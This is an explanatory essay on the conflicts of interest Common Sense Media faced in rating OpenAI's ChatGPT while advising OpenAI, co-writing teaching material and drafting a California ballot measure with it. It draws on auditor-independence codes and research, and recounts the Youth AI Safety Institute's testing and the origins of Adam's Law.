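# Can AI raters stay independent when they build products with AI labs?

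## What does it mean to rate a company and build with it?

An AI rater is an organisation that publishes judgements of AI products for people who cannot test those products themselves, such as parents, teachers and lawmakers. Some raters also take grants from the companies they rate, write teaching material with them, advise them on features or campaign with them for a law. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit known for its age ratings of films and games, does all four. It has worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since January 2024, and in October 2026 its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Accountants, credit-rating agencies and medical researchers faced the same conflicts of interest long before AI companies existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from those fields.

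### Why people rely on raters

A parent can watch a film before a child does, but a chatbot is harder to check because it can answer the same question differently on different days and its maker can change it overnight. The worst failures may appear only in conversations that a parent would never think to start. For its rating *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts between mid-July and late September on accounts with registered ages from 13 to 19. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. No family and few schools could do this kind of testing themselves.

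Meanwhile the products are already in use. Nine in ten tweens and teens use AI, according to figures that the Youth AI Safety Institute takes from its parent organisation's research, and 37% have used it to talk about feelings or personal problems. (A rater has some interest in showing that the need for ratings is large, though nothing suggests that these numbers are wrong.)

AI companies also test their own products, but buyers have reason to discount the results. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), Bruce Reed, head of AI at Common Sense Media, says that people do not trust the industry to decide what is acceptable for children. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, gives an economic reason to trust outsiders more. An auditor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality of its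 assessments, so a bad one hurts its business. This argument weakens once the auditor has other business with the company, because it then has that business to lose as well.

### How a rating comes about

A rater first chooses which product to test. When the Institute launched, Common Sense Media (2026) promised to test the products that children use most. That rule is sensible, but it leaves the rater to choose the order and timing of the tests. These choices matter because readers also draw conclusions about the safety of unrated products, and some parents will take the lack of a rating as reassurance.

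The rater sets the criteria, including both the questions and the pass mark. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists eight principles, including keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. Within these, it singles out five categories of harm that can be irreversible, which it calls "Red Lines": suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, beliefs that reflect impaired reality, and disordered eating. The current pass mark for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%.

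Testers also need access. The Institute asks the company for information and completes its evaluation whether or not the company answers. It can do this with a consumer chatbot because anyone can open an account. Deeper work is harder to do without the company's help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who sees their models and in what form, and the Institute has asked OpenAI for access to products before release. So even a rater that takes no money may want access that only the company can give.

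Researchers test by playing teenagers of various temperaments, and they often run a prompt several times because the answers vary. The psychiatrists had marked 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts in the ChatGPT test set as warranting a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 77% of those 201 prompts before the teen mode launched and 74% after, and it missed the 95% mark on three of the five Red Lines.

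The Institute converts such figures into one of five levels, from Minimal to Unacceptable, based on how severe and how likely each harm is. A negligible harm is rated Low at worst, even when testers expect it to happen. A severe harm is rated High if it is unlikely and Unacceptable if it is any more likely than that. One severe harm at meaningful frequency can determine the overall rating, because that rating is not an average. The result can therefore depend on whether someone calls a severe harm "unlikely" or "infrequent", and the Institute acknowledges that its researchers and advisers set ratings by judgement, not by formula.

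The company sees the findings before publication and may correct facts, but it cannot approve or edit them. For example, the Institute reported that more than a dozen new test accounts sent parents no alerts despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI replied that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some, but not all, of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that. The Institute printed the objection in an editorial note and stood by its interpretation.

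A published rating reaches more people than the method behind it. The California School Boards Association reported an earlier rating to its readers in *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health*. Lawmakers see the findings too. Common Sense Media cited its own research in support of AB 1064, a 2025 California bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors. Few of these readers and lawmakers will check how the testers chose their prompts. They rely on the rater to have chosen well, so they have reason to care about the rater's other interests.

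### Having a conflict and being biased by it

Someone has a conflict of interest when a second interest could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. A judge whose brother is a party to a lawsuit has a conflict before hearing any evidence, and still has it after ruling against the brother. Bias means that the second interest did sway the judgement. A rater is captured when its judgements systematically serve the companies it rates, so a single rating, lenient or harsh, can't show whether a rater is captured.

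Accountants make a similar distinction. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), published by the professional body ACCA, reprints the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which more than 130 jurisdictions recognise or use in some form. Under the code, independence of mind is a state in which nothing compromises a person's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that something had compromised that judgement. Readers cannot inspect a rater's mind, and even the rater may not notice their own bias, which the code recognises can be unconscious.

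When Hendrix asked about the Institute's industry funding, Reed answered that the companies have no say in tests or results and that Common Sense Media has a record of criticising them. This is relevant evidence about bias, but the conflict of interest remains.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) covers political and ideological conflicts of interest as well as financial ones. It treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure (telling readers about the tie) and recusal (having a conflicted person withdraw from a particular judgement). Political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

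### The kinds of tie

The table lists ties from loosest to closest, based roughly on how much of the rater's own work ends up in what it may later judge.

| Tie | What the rater gets | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| General grant | Money for any purpose | A place on a list of supporters |
| Grant for the rating programme | Staff and testing capacity | Credit for supporting outside scrutiny |
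| Licence to display ratings | Reach, and a fee if the contract sets one | Trusted information beside its listings |
| Curation of a company's shop | Influence over what children find there | A selection that parents trust |
| Joint teaching material | A way into classrooms | Better-informed users and a respected name on the lesson |
| Advice on a feature | Influence on the design | Expertise, and perhaps a kind word at launch |
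| Joint authorship of a law | A powerful ally | A say in the rules, and one opponent fewer |

A general grant that covers half a rater's salaries may influence its judgement more than one unpaid afternoon of advice, even though giving advice means working more closely with the company.

Common Sense Media has examples of most of these. Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit affiliated with OpenAI, help fund the Institute. Common Sense Media also has display partnerships that put its ratings on film listings on the streaming platform Plex and on product pages at the retailer Target. A store that displays a rater's scores has a financial interest in sales, but the rater did not help make the products.

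In January 2024, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they would select family-friendly GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, for OpenAI's GPT Store (Common Sense Media, 2024). They then released a free course on AI for schoolteachers, which Common Sense Media called the first milestone of the partnership. Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI on the parental controls it launched for ChatGPT in September 2025.

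Working together on a law is the closest tie between a rater and a lab, because a law binds competitors and outlasts any product. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged two competing California ballot initiatives into one measure on children and chatbots (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense Media describes itself as the author and OpenAI as a supporter, so the two are joint authors only in a loose sense. The measure would have required independent safety audits, which are similar to a rater's work. The partners halted it after other child-safety groups objected (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026), but two later bills sought to build on its framework. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning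 teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

Co-development means a rater working with a company it rates on a product, feature, guide, shop selection or rule. It includes curation and everything below it in the table.

### The accountants' five threats

The accountants' code sorts the dangers to independence into five categories. It does not bind AI raters, but the categories fit them well.

A self-interest threat is the danger that a financial or other interest will improperly influence a judgement. The Institute's industry funding is a clear example. The Institute names its company funders on its website but doesn't disclose the amounts, so readers cannot tell how much of its $20 million annual budget it would lose if one of them stopped funding it.

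A self-review threat arises when people must evaluate work that they or their colleagues did earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credited Common Sense Media, among others, with helping to inform the company's approach, and quoted Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who called the controls "a good starting point". Torney now leads standards and evaluations at the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose 2026 tests included those controls. Despite this threat, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" 24 days after the controls launched. The Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* later said that the testers had found gaps after the controls came out.

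Advocacy becomes a threat when someone promotes a client's position so strongly that they lose objectivity. The ballot measure is the nearest AI example, although Common Sense Media would say that OpenAI came to share its position. Reed told Hendrix that the Institute will not do advocacy but that Common Sense Media will continue to. The Institute operates under Common Sense Media, so the separation is within one organisation.

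Familiarity is the danger that a long or close relationship will make a judge too sympathetic. Reed described dealing directly with "the top people" at the AI companies, and argued that this is necessary because the companies must do most of the work of making products safe. The field is also small, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that barring all experts with conflicts of interest could leave too few qualified auditors. It proposes instead that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit.

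The code defines intimidation as pressure, real or perceived. Reed said that companies yell at Common Sense Media "all the time" over its ratings. Outside researchers can face worse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that those who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

### What building adds to funding

A rater that only takes a company's money is still judging someone else's work. If it fails the product, it may lose the next grant. It can prepare for that by finding other donors and, as a last resort, it can return the money. The usual remedy is editorial independence, which means the rater alone controls what it tests, concludes and publishes. The Institute says it has full editorial independence.

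Co-development leads to self-review, because a rater that tests a shipped feature it helped to shape is partly testing its own advice. Editorial independence is a poor defence against this, since the rater may be reluctant to find fault even without pressure from the company. The rater also can't take back its advice the way it could return a grant. Giving the test to a colleague helps less than one might expect, because the accountants' definition of self-review includes reviewing work by anyone in the same organisation. Some rules forbid auditors from certain kinds of self-review outright.

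Standards written to address financial conflicts of interest can miss other kinds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to, at a minimum, keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties or rewards that depend on the outcome. An unpaid adviser with full editorial control could meet most of these requirements and still end up grading its own suggestions.

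Co-development also gives the rater and the company a shared public reputation. When the 2024 partnership began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would ensure that families could use the company's tools "with confidence". A donor can also benefit from a rater's good name, but a partner uses it to support a particular product. If that product later does badly, parents may ask why the rater lent its name to it, which gives the rater a reason to rate it leniently. An embarrassed rater could equally rate the product too harshly to show its distance, and that would also bias the rating.

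A rater can have a shared reputation with a company without much self-review. OpenAI named Common Sense Media alongside other advocacy groups, experts and two state attorneys general, and did not specify who had suggested what. If Common Sense Media contributed little, it had little of its own work to review, but its name was still on the announcement.

The argument for accepting these risks is that advice can improve a product before millions of children use it, while a rating comes afterwards. Common Sense Media says that before any partnership it asks whether the partnership helps children, whether real change can happen, and whether its own independence remains intact. The second question favours close ties because it requires meaningful influence over products or guidance. The third leaves the rater to judge its own independence. The accountants' code requires that judgement to be made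 from the viewpoint of a reasonable and informed outsider.

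## What did Common Sense Media and OpenAI do together?

The relationship began as an ordinary one between a rater and a company it rates. In September 2023, Common Sense Media (2023) announced a framework for rating AI products and named OpenAI and Khan Academy, an online-learning nonprofit, among the first participants. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder and chief executive, said that the public needed a "trusted, independent third-party rating system" and that tech companies had repeatedly put profits before families. Parents would be able to read the ratings like nutrition labels, without understanding the technology. Steyer also offered them to lawmakers and regulators as a basis for new rules.

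Common Sense Media did not explain what participation involved. If OpenAI only answered questions about its products, the tie was looser than a general grant, which is the loosest on the ladder of ties, because a rater needs information about the products it rates.

### Guides and a family-friendly shop

Four months later, on 29 January 2024, Steyer and Sam Altman announced a partnership between the two organisations on stage at Common Sense Media's summit on children and families. Common Sense Media said they would begin with AI guidelines and educational material for parents, teachers and young people, and a selection of GPTs "based on Common Sense ratings and standards".

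The partnership created two ties between Common Sense Media and OpenAI: joint teaching material and curation of OpenAI's GPT Store. The curation is more awkward for a rater, because calling a GPT family-friendly also vouches to some extent for the ChatGPT underneath. Under the plan, the ratings would also help OpenAI stock its store as well as inform parents.

Steyer justified the partnership by saying its guides and curation would teach families and educators to use ChatGPT safely and so avoid unintended consequences. Altman said the partnership would strengthen OpenAI's safety work. In a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Safe AI tools for young people*, he also argued that humans are tool users and that it would be a mistake not to teach people to use the tools they will encounter in the world. Neither organisation mentioned any payment in the announcement.

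Steyer had worked closely with the industry before. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, he is on first-name terms with the entrepreneurs whose products his group wants regulated, and runs Common Sense Media partly like a business, with only half its funding coming from philanthropy.

It is unclear how much resulted from the GPT selection. Common Sense Media counted the teachers' course, ten months later, as the partnership's first milestone. The announcement of the course described the partnership's purpose as creating guidelines and educational materials, and did not mention the GPT Store.

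### A course for teachers

The course, "ChatGPT Foundations for K-12 Educators", came out in November 2024 after trials in nearly a dozen American school districts. Its eight lessons were meant to take an hour in total and covered the basics of AI, data privacy, ethical use and ideas for daily work. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who would later praise the parental controls, said in its announcement that seven in ten students were already using tools like ChatGPT for schoolwork and that teachers needed support. Leah Belsky, the head of OpenAI's education business, said the company wanted to equip educators to use its tools thoughtfully, and called Common Sense "a trusted organization".

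Reuters' *OpenAI launches free AI training course for teachers* (2024) placed the launch in the context of OpenAI's growing efforts to promote ChatGPT's role in education. Both partners may well have wanted better-prepared teachers, but the course taught ChatGPT by name, and only OpenAI gains when a teacher picks ChatGPT over a competitor.

Banerji (2024) reported in *What OpenAI's PD for Teachers Does—and Doesn't—Do* that about 10,000 educators took the course in its first two weeks. Torney said that 98% of teachers had found new ideas or strategies in it. Outside specialists were less impressed by its treatment of risk. Eric Curts, who coaches Ohio school districts on AI, called it a good introduction and liked its repeated warnings against entering students' personal information. But he spends one hour of a three-hour training on risks, whereas the course had only a short section on them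 and left out plagiarism and deepfakes. Drew Olssen, technology coordinator of an Arizona district that piloted the course, found its account of the risks surface-level. Pat Yongpradit, who leads the school initiative TeachAI, would have liked examples of specific biases and of tasks for which teachers should not use AI at all.

Torney answered that busy teachers needed essential skills quickly and that more training would follow. The gaps are weak evidence that OpenAI softened the course, since any one-hour course for beginners leaves a lot out. Still, a rater's main job is to explain risks to people who can't assess them, and several specialists thought this course, which carried Common Sense Media's name, explained the risks too thinly.

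### Advice on a feature, and a busy October

Common Sense Media worked more closely with OpenAI on the parental controls of September 2025, advising on the feature. Consumer Reports described this role more directly than OpenAI had, calling Common Sense Media a nonprofit that "helped advise OpenAI on the development of these ...".

The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off voice, memory and image generation. Linked teenagers also get stricter content filters. If OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and alerts the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI said it was designing these alerts with "mental health and teen experts", whom it did not name. So Common Sense Media may have had little or nothing to do with the alerts that later failed the Institute's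 tests.

Torney also qualified his support for the controls, telling Consumer Reports that "savvy teens can easily bypass parental controls". OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the safeguards were not foolproof.

The next few weeks show how many roles Common Sense Media was playing at once. On 13 October 2025 it attacked the "Big Tech lobby" over the veto of AB 1064, the companion-chatbot bill that it had sponsored. Four days later, Kelly (2025), in *Common Sense Media Launches Free Advanced AI Course for Teachers*, reported on a follow-up course that promised teachers, among other things, mastery of ChatGPT's capabilities. Before the month was out, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk". A teacher could have enrolled in the course one week and read the rating the next. (The two are compatible, because a product can be risky for teenagers and useful to adults, but a teacher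 would need to know that the rating was about teenagers.)

### Two ballot measures become one

AB 1064, Common Sense Media's bill, would have required companies to show that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the bill's veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. OpenAI's lobbyists had fought the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. That same year, OpenAI was taking Common Sense Media's advice on a product.

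That autumn Common Sense Media filed a proposed ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, with provisions similar to those of the vetoed bill. California lets citizens put a proposed law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. In December OpenAI filed a competing measure. CalMatters compared the two and found that OpenAI's largely reflected existing law. It mirrored a 2025 statute that requires makers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

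Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter rules by making the milder ones more popular, even if voters approved both. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative. The filing also gave Common Sense Media a strong reason to negotiate, because the group faced a campaign against a far richer opponent. In 2020, DoorDash, Uber and other gig-work companies had spent $200 million on one successful California measure.

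Common Sense Media and OpenAI filed a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on 8 January 2026 and announced it the next day. OpenAI accepted many provisions that its own measure had lacked. The act would require companies to estimate users' ages, stop targeting advertising at children, and get parental consent before selling or sharing children's data. Common Sense Media also listed parental controls with self-harm alerts, annual risk assessments, independent audits, and a ban on chatbots that foster emotional dependence or simulate romance with minors.

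Common Sense Media made concessions too. CalMatters reported that the merged measure dropped the group's proposed bans on smartphones for students in California schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. The group's original measure had also included a private right of action, which lets people who were harmed sue the company themselves. The partners replaced it with enforcement by the state attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Overall, OpenAI probably moved further from its starting point. But the private right of action may have been the provision that worried it most, because families were already suing it over deaths they linked to ChatGPT.

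Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media appealed to the company as a partner because of its credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was vital to OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". Steyer, also speaking to KQED, cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger protections among California voters of every party, and said he would use whatever combination of strategies got rules enacted. In the announcement, he said that competing measures would only have confused voters.

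Lehane's answer is unusually candid about what a company gains from such a tie. OpenAI wanted to use Common Sense Media's credibility, which comes largely from its ratings, in a political campaign. The two organizations wrote a law together, which is the closest tie on the ladder.

OpenAI also pledged $10 million to promote the measure, the Wall Street Journal reported in January. The pledge was for the campaign and was not a grant to Common Sense Media. Even so, a nonprofit doesn't have to raise the money itself when its partner pays for a campaign.

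### The objections

Some lawmakers welcomed the truce but wanted to write the law themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said she was pleased to see the two sides join forces and that the Legislature's role remained unchanged. Senator Steve Padilla, whose 2025 statute OpenAI had copied, called the deal an important milestone. But he objected that the measure would amend the state constitution, making the rules hard to update, and said legislative hearings would give the public more of a say.

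Other child-safety groups were harsher. Within weeks, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, which had both sponsored AI laws, sent lawmakers a letter criticizing the measure. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, they mainly objected that it protected children only from narrowly defined "severe harms". The definition left out mental and emotional distress caused by companion chatbots, and the groups feared this would shield companies from liability for harm to children's mental health.

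John Bennett of CITED also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying alongside Common Sense Media. He further objected that once voters approved the measure, changing it would take a two-thirds vote of the Legislature. If the rules proved too weak, OpenAI would need the support of only a third of legislators to block a change. Common Sense Media did not directly address the letter's points, but replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it.

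In March a larger coalition wrote to OpenAI, asking it to withdraw the measure and dissolve the committee behind it while lawmakers worked on a bill. The more than two dozen signatories, by Decrypt's count, included the AI policy nonprofit Encode AI, the Center for Humane Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC (2026) said that the measure would lock in child-safety rules that were too narrow and limit families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them. The letter noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

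The objection about who writes the rules would apply to any text that OpenAI backed, however strict. The objections about liability and the definition of harm depend on the wording, and they are more damaging to Common Sense Media, which claimed to have written it. Its defence was that a compromise that takes effect protects more children than a stronger bill that the governor vetoes. That position is reasonable for an advocacy group but harder for a rater to justify, because parents expect a rating to reflect what is safe, not what a company could be persuaded to accept.

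### The coalition that OpenAI paid for

On the day the partners filed their measure, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported that OpenAI was the committee's only funder and that several child-safety groups had let the committee use their names without knowing this. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog, retells the Standard's findings in detail and is obviously hostile to OpenAI.

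In that account, the emails sent to child-safety groups in February described the ballot initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March the coalition was asking groups to endorse general policy principles, and the small print naming OpenAI was gone. Neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. Two of the 14 organisations listed as members at the launch resigned once they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter.

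One nonprofit leader quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after learning of OpenAI's involvement. Wilkins calls the coalition a front group in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

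OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. In its *Statement of Members* (2026), a California filing that Ann O'Leary signed for the company on 22 January, the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who searched the state's records could have found the sponsor, but a small charity that receives a friendly email about child safety has little reason to search. Television viewers could also have been misled. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the group existed independently. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics summarised the story in *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

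O'Leary had earlier taken a strict view of hidden funding when it concerned OpenAI's critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and other small advocacy groups that opposed its move to a for-profit structure, and O'Leary, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, said that the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. She wanted, in her words, "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". (Encode, which later signed the March letter, therefore had a quarrel of its own with the company.)

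OpenAI was responsible for the coalition's conduct. OpenAI's lawyers set up the committee, OpenAI paid for it, and public-affairs firms working for the committee handled the outreach. None of these reporters shows that Common Sense Media wrote or approved the emails, or knew what the emails left out. Common Sense Media is responsible for other choices, including negotiating without its allies and dropping the private right of action.

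The partnership had also given OpenAI a way to use Common Sense Media's reputation. The February emails worked, where they did, because child-safety groups trusted the name "Common Sense". The statement that it sponsored the initiative was true but incomplete. Lehane had said in January that this trust was what attracted OpenAI. A rater that campaigns with a company can insist on approving every use of its name, but the partners' announcement includes no such condition.

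### From ballot measure to Adam's Law

After Common Sense Media met in February with groups that objected to the measure, the partners put it on hold and turned to the Legislature, which is why the March letter asked OpenAI to withdraw it fully. The bill that eventually passed, Senate Bill 1119, came from Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It became known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him.

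OpenAI lobbied on the bill throughout, though a year earlier it had argued against state-level AI laws altogether. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that O'Leary worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks sometimes became heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, by then a funder of the Youth AI Safety Institute, negotiated its way out of the bill's requirements by arguing that it does not allow users under 18.

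On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom in support of the bill. O'Leary, who signed the letter, traced the bill to the company's "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act", which Common Sense Media says it wrote. She also presented ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had announced ten days earlier, as proof that the company was already carrying out the bill's commitments. She praised the bill for treating AI differently from social media and for preserving teenagers' access to features such as memory.

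Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. It also limits advertising aimed at children and requires parental controls, in-app crisis support and independent audits. Much of this was in the ballot measure.

The law's liability rules are its clearest departure from what the critics had feared. Forlini reports that companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including emotionally manipulative replies that foster reliance on the chatbot or isolate users from family and friends. CITED thought the ballot measure's definition would miss this type of harm. The Legislature can also revise an ordinary statute more easily than a measure that voters have approved.

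It is hard to say how much credit the partnership deserves. It got OpenAI, which had fought AB 1064, to publicly accept age checks, audits and advertising limits, so the company could hardly oppose the same ideas in a later bill. But legislators were already working on the subject, and the law improved on the partners' text partly because other groups refused to support that text.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute and its funders

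Common Sense Media expanded its testing while legislators were still negotiating. On 5 May 2026, it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, modelled on the crash-test programmes that rate cars. The Institute publishes ratings, sets safety standards and builds open-source tests that developers can run on their own models.

Common Sense Media listed the funders in two groups. The philanthropic group is the Walton Family Foundation and five people from finance and venture capital, including Jim Coulter of the investment firm TPG and the hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones. The "industry-related" group is Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. On the ladder, the industry group's money is a grant for the rating programme. That is a much looser tie than the ballot measure, but it is closer to the ratings than a general grant would be because it helps pay for the tests.

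Common Sense Media was right to list the OpenAI Foundation with industry. The Foundation is a nonprofit, but its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give away when the company does well. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business inside it. When it restructured that business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change after the company promised the nonprofit roughly 25% of its assets, according to CalMatters. That made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, with $130 billion according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

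Critics in the Chronicle's article contrast this with the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies. Those conversions created foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the companies that funded them. The OpenAI Foundation remains closely bound to OpenAI. A grant from the foundation differs from a payment out of the company's marketing budget, but a harsh rating of ChatGPT could still reduce the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI.

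The funders said they wanted outside scrutiny. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation said that AI should suit different stages of development and that this is why "independent evaluation and public accountability matter". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, spoke of working with independent experts so that companies build AI responsibly. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, said that sound research and clear standards would be essential. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media told Hendrix that it would be great if government did this testing, but that the current government was "not in the mood". He said a mix of philanthropic and company money was a way to start quickly.

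Five months after the launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product that O'Leary had presented to the governor as a model of the new law's protections.

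## How can joint work bend a rating without anyone lying?

A rating depends on many small decisions, most of which have more than one defensible answer. A rater with a tie to a company can favor it in several of them without publishing anything false. Common Sense Media had an opportunity to do this when it tested OpenAI's parental controls. It had already advised on the controls and praised them, so failing them meant criticizing its own advice. But it went on to rate ChatGPT harshly, so this case is not evidence that it was lenient.

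### From choosing a product to publishing a result

According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mention using ChatGPT, so a children's rater could hardly ignore it. But the rater has more freedom over when to test it, and a rater that also advises the company often knows what the company plans to fix. When OpenAI launched the controls, it expected to refine and expand them, and it was still working out when to contact the emergency services about a teenager in danger. A tester who knows that a better version is two months away has a decent reason to wait for it. If a company shares nothing, the same tester has no such reason and might test its half-finished product at once.

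The next decision is which harms to look for. The Youth AI Safety Institute builds a custom test plan for each product, and both the choice of Red Lines and the pass marks can vary from plan to plan. People who advised on a feature will have good ideas about how it can break, but they are also likely to miss whatever they missed the first time. OpenAI's controls work only on linked accounts, and a teenager can refuse the link or undo it later, although the parent gets a notification if the teenager undoes it. An adviser who accepted this design as a sensible compromise may test only linked accounts and treat the teenager who never links as somebody else's problem. A stranger might start with that teenager. (Robbie Torney's public warning about savvy teenagers suggests that Common Sense Media had not overlooked this particular gap.)

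Access to the company can make a rater's tests more accurate, because the rater learns more about how the product works. The rater also hears the company's explanations. Suppose that, during testing, the company's engineers mention a delay like the three hours that OpenAI says its alerts need after accounts are linked. The testers might properly discard the runs that failed because of the delay and start again. If a competitor's product had a similar delay but its engineers never spoke to the testers, its failures would stay in the results. Each decision would be reasonable on its own, but readers could no longer compare the two ratings.

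Borderline results leave the most room for judgement. For example, self-harm alerts might sometimes fail to reach parents, and the testers might class this as "infrequent". The Institute's scale would then rate the harm Moderate if its consequences are "considerable", High if they are "significant" and Unacceptable if they are "severe". The mildest label is defensible because an alert is an extra precaution, and a teenager whose alert fails is no worse off than one whose parents never had alerts. The harshest is also defensible, since parents who rely on alerts may stop watching for other signs. An adviser who recommended the alerts as an extra precaution will probably find the mild label more natural. The Institute also gives less weight to features that families can opt out of than to those they can't avoid, and parents can opt out of the alerts.

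Wording can soften a result after the scoring is done. "Four alerts in five reached parents" and "one alert in five never arrived" describe the same test. Torney's phrase at the launch, "a good starting point", could describe controls that work nearly always or about half the time. Once an organisation has published a phrase like that, "needs further work" is more consistent with that statement than "failed".

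Some findings never reach the public. An adviser who notices a fault will normally tell the company in private, and children benefit if the company fixes it quickly. But parents who relied on the faulty version never hear about it, and the product ends up with a cleaner public record than a competitor whose faults came out in a rating. The Institute partly addresses this by noting in its reports any change a company makes before publication, but an adviser may spot faults long before an assessment begins, when there is no report to record them in.

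### Experiments on divided loyalties

People can make all of these choices in good faith. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest have compromised them. Economists and lawyers have more often assumed that auditors can choose to be objective, so heavy enough penalties should make them so.

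*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can drop a partisan view when they want to. The study began with 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%.

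That gap is modest. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance. But the experiment gave them very little reason to be biased, since the client was hypothetical and nobody had to justify an answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

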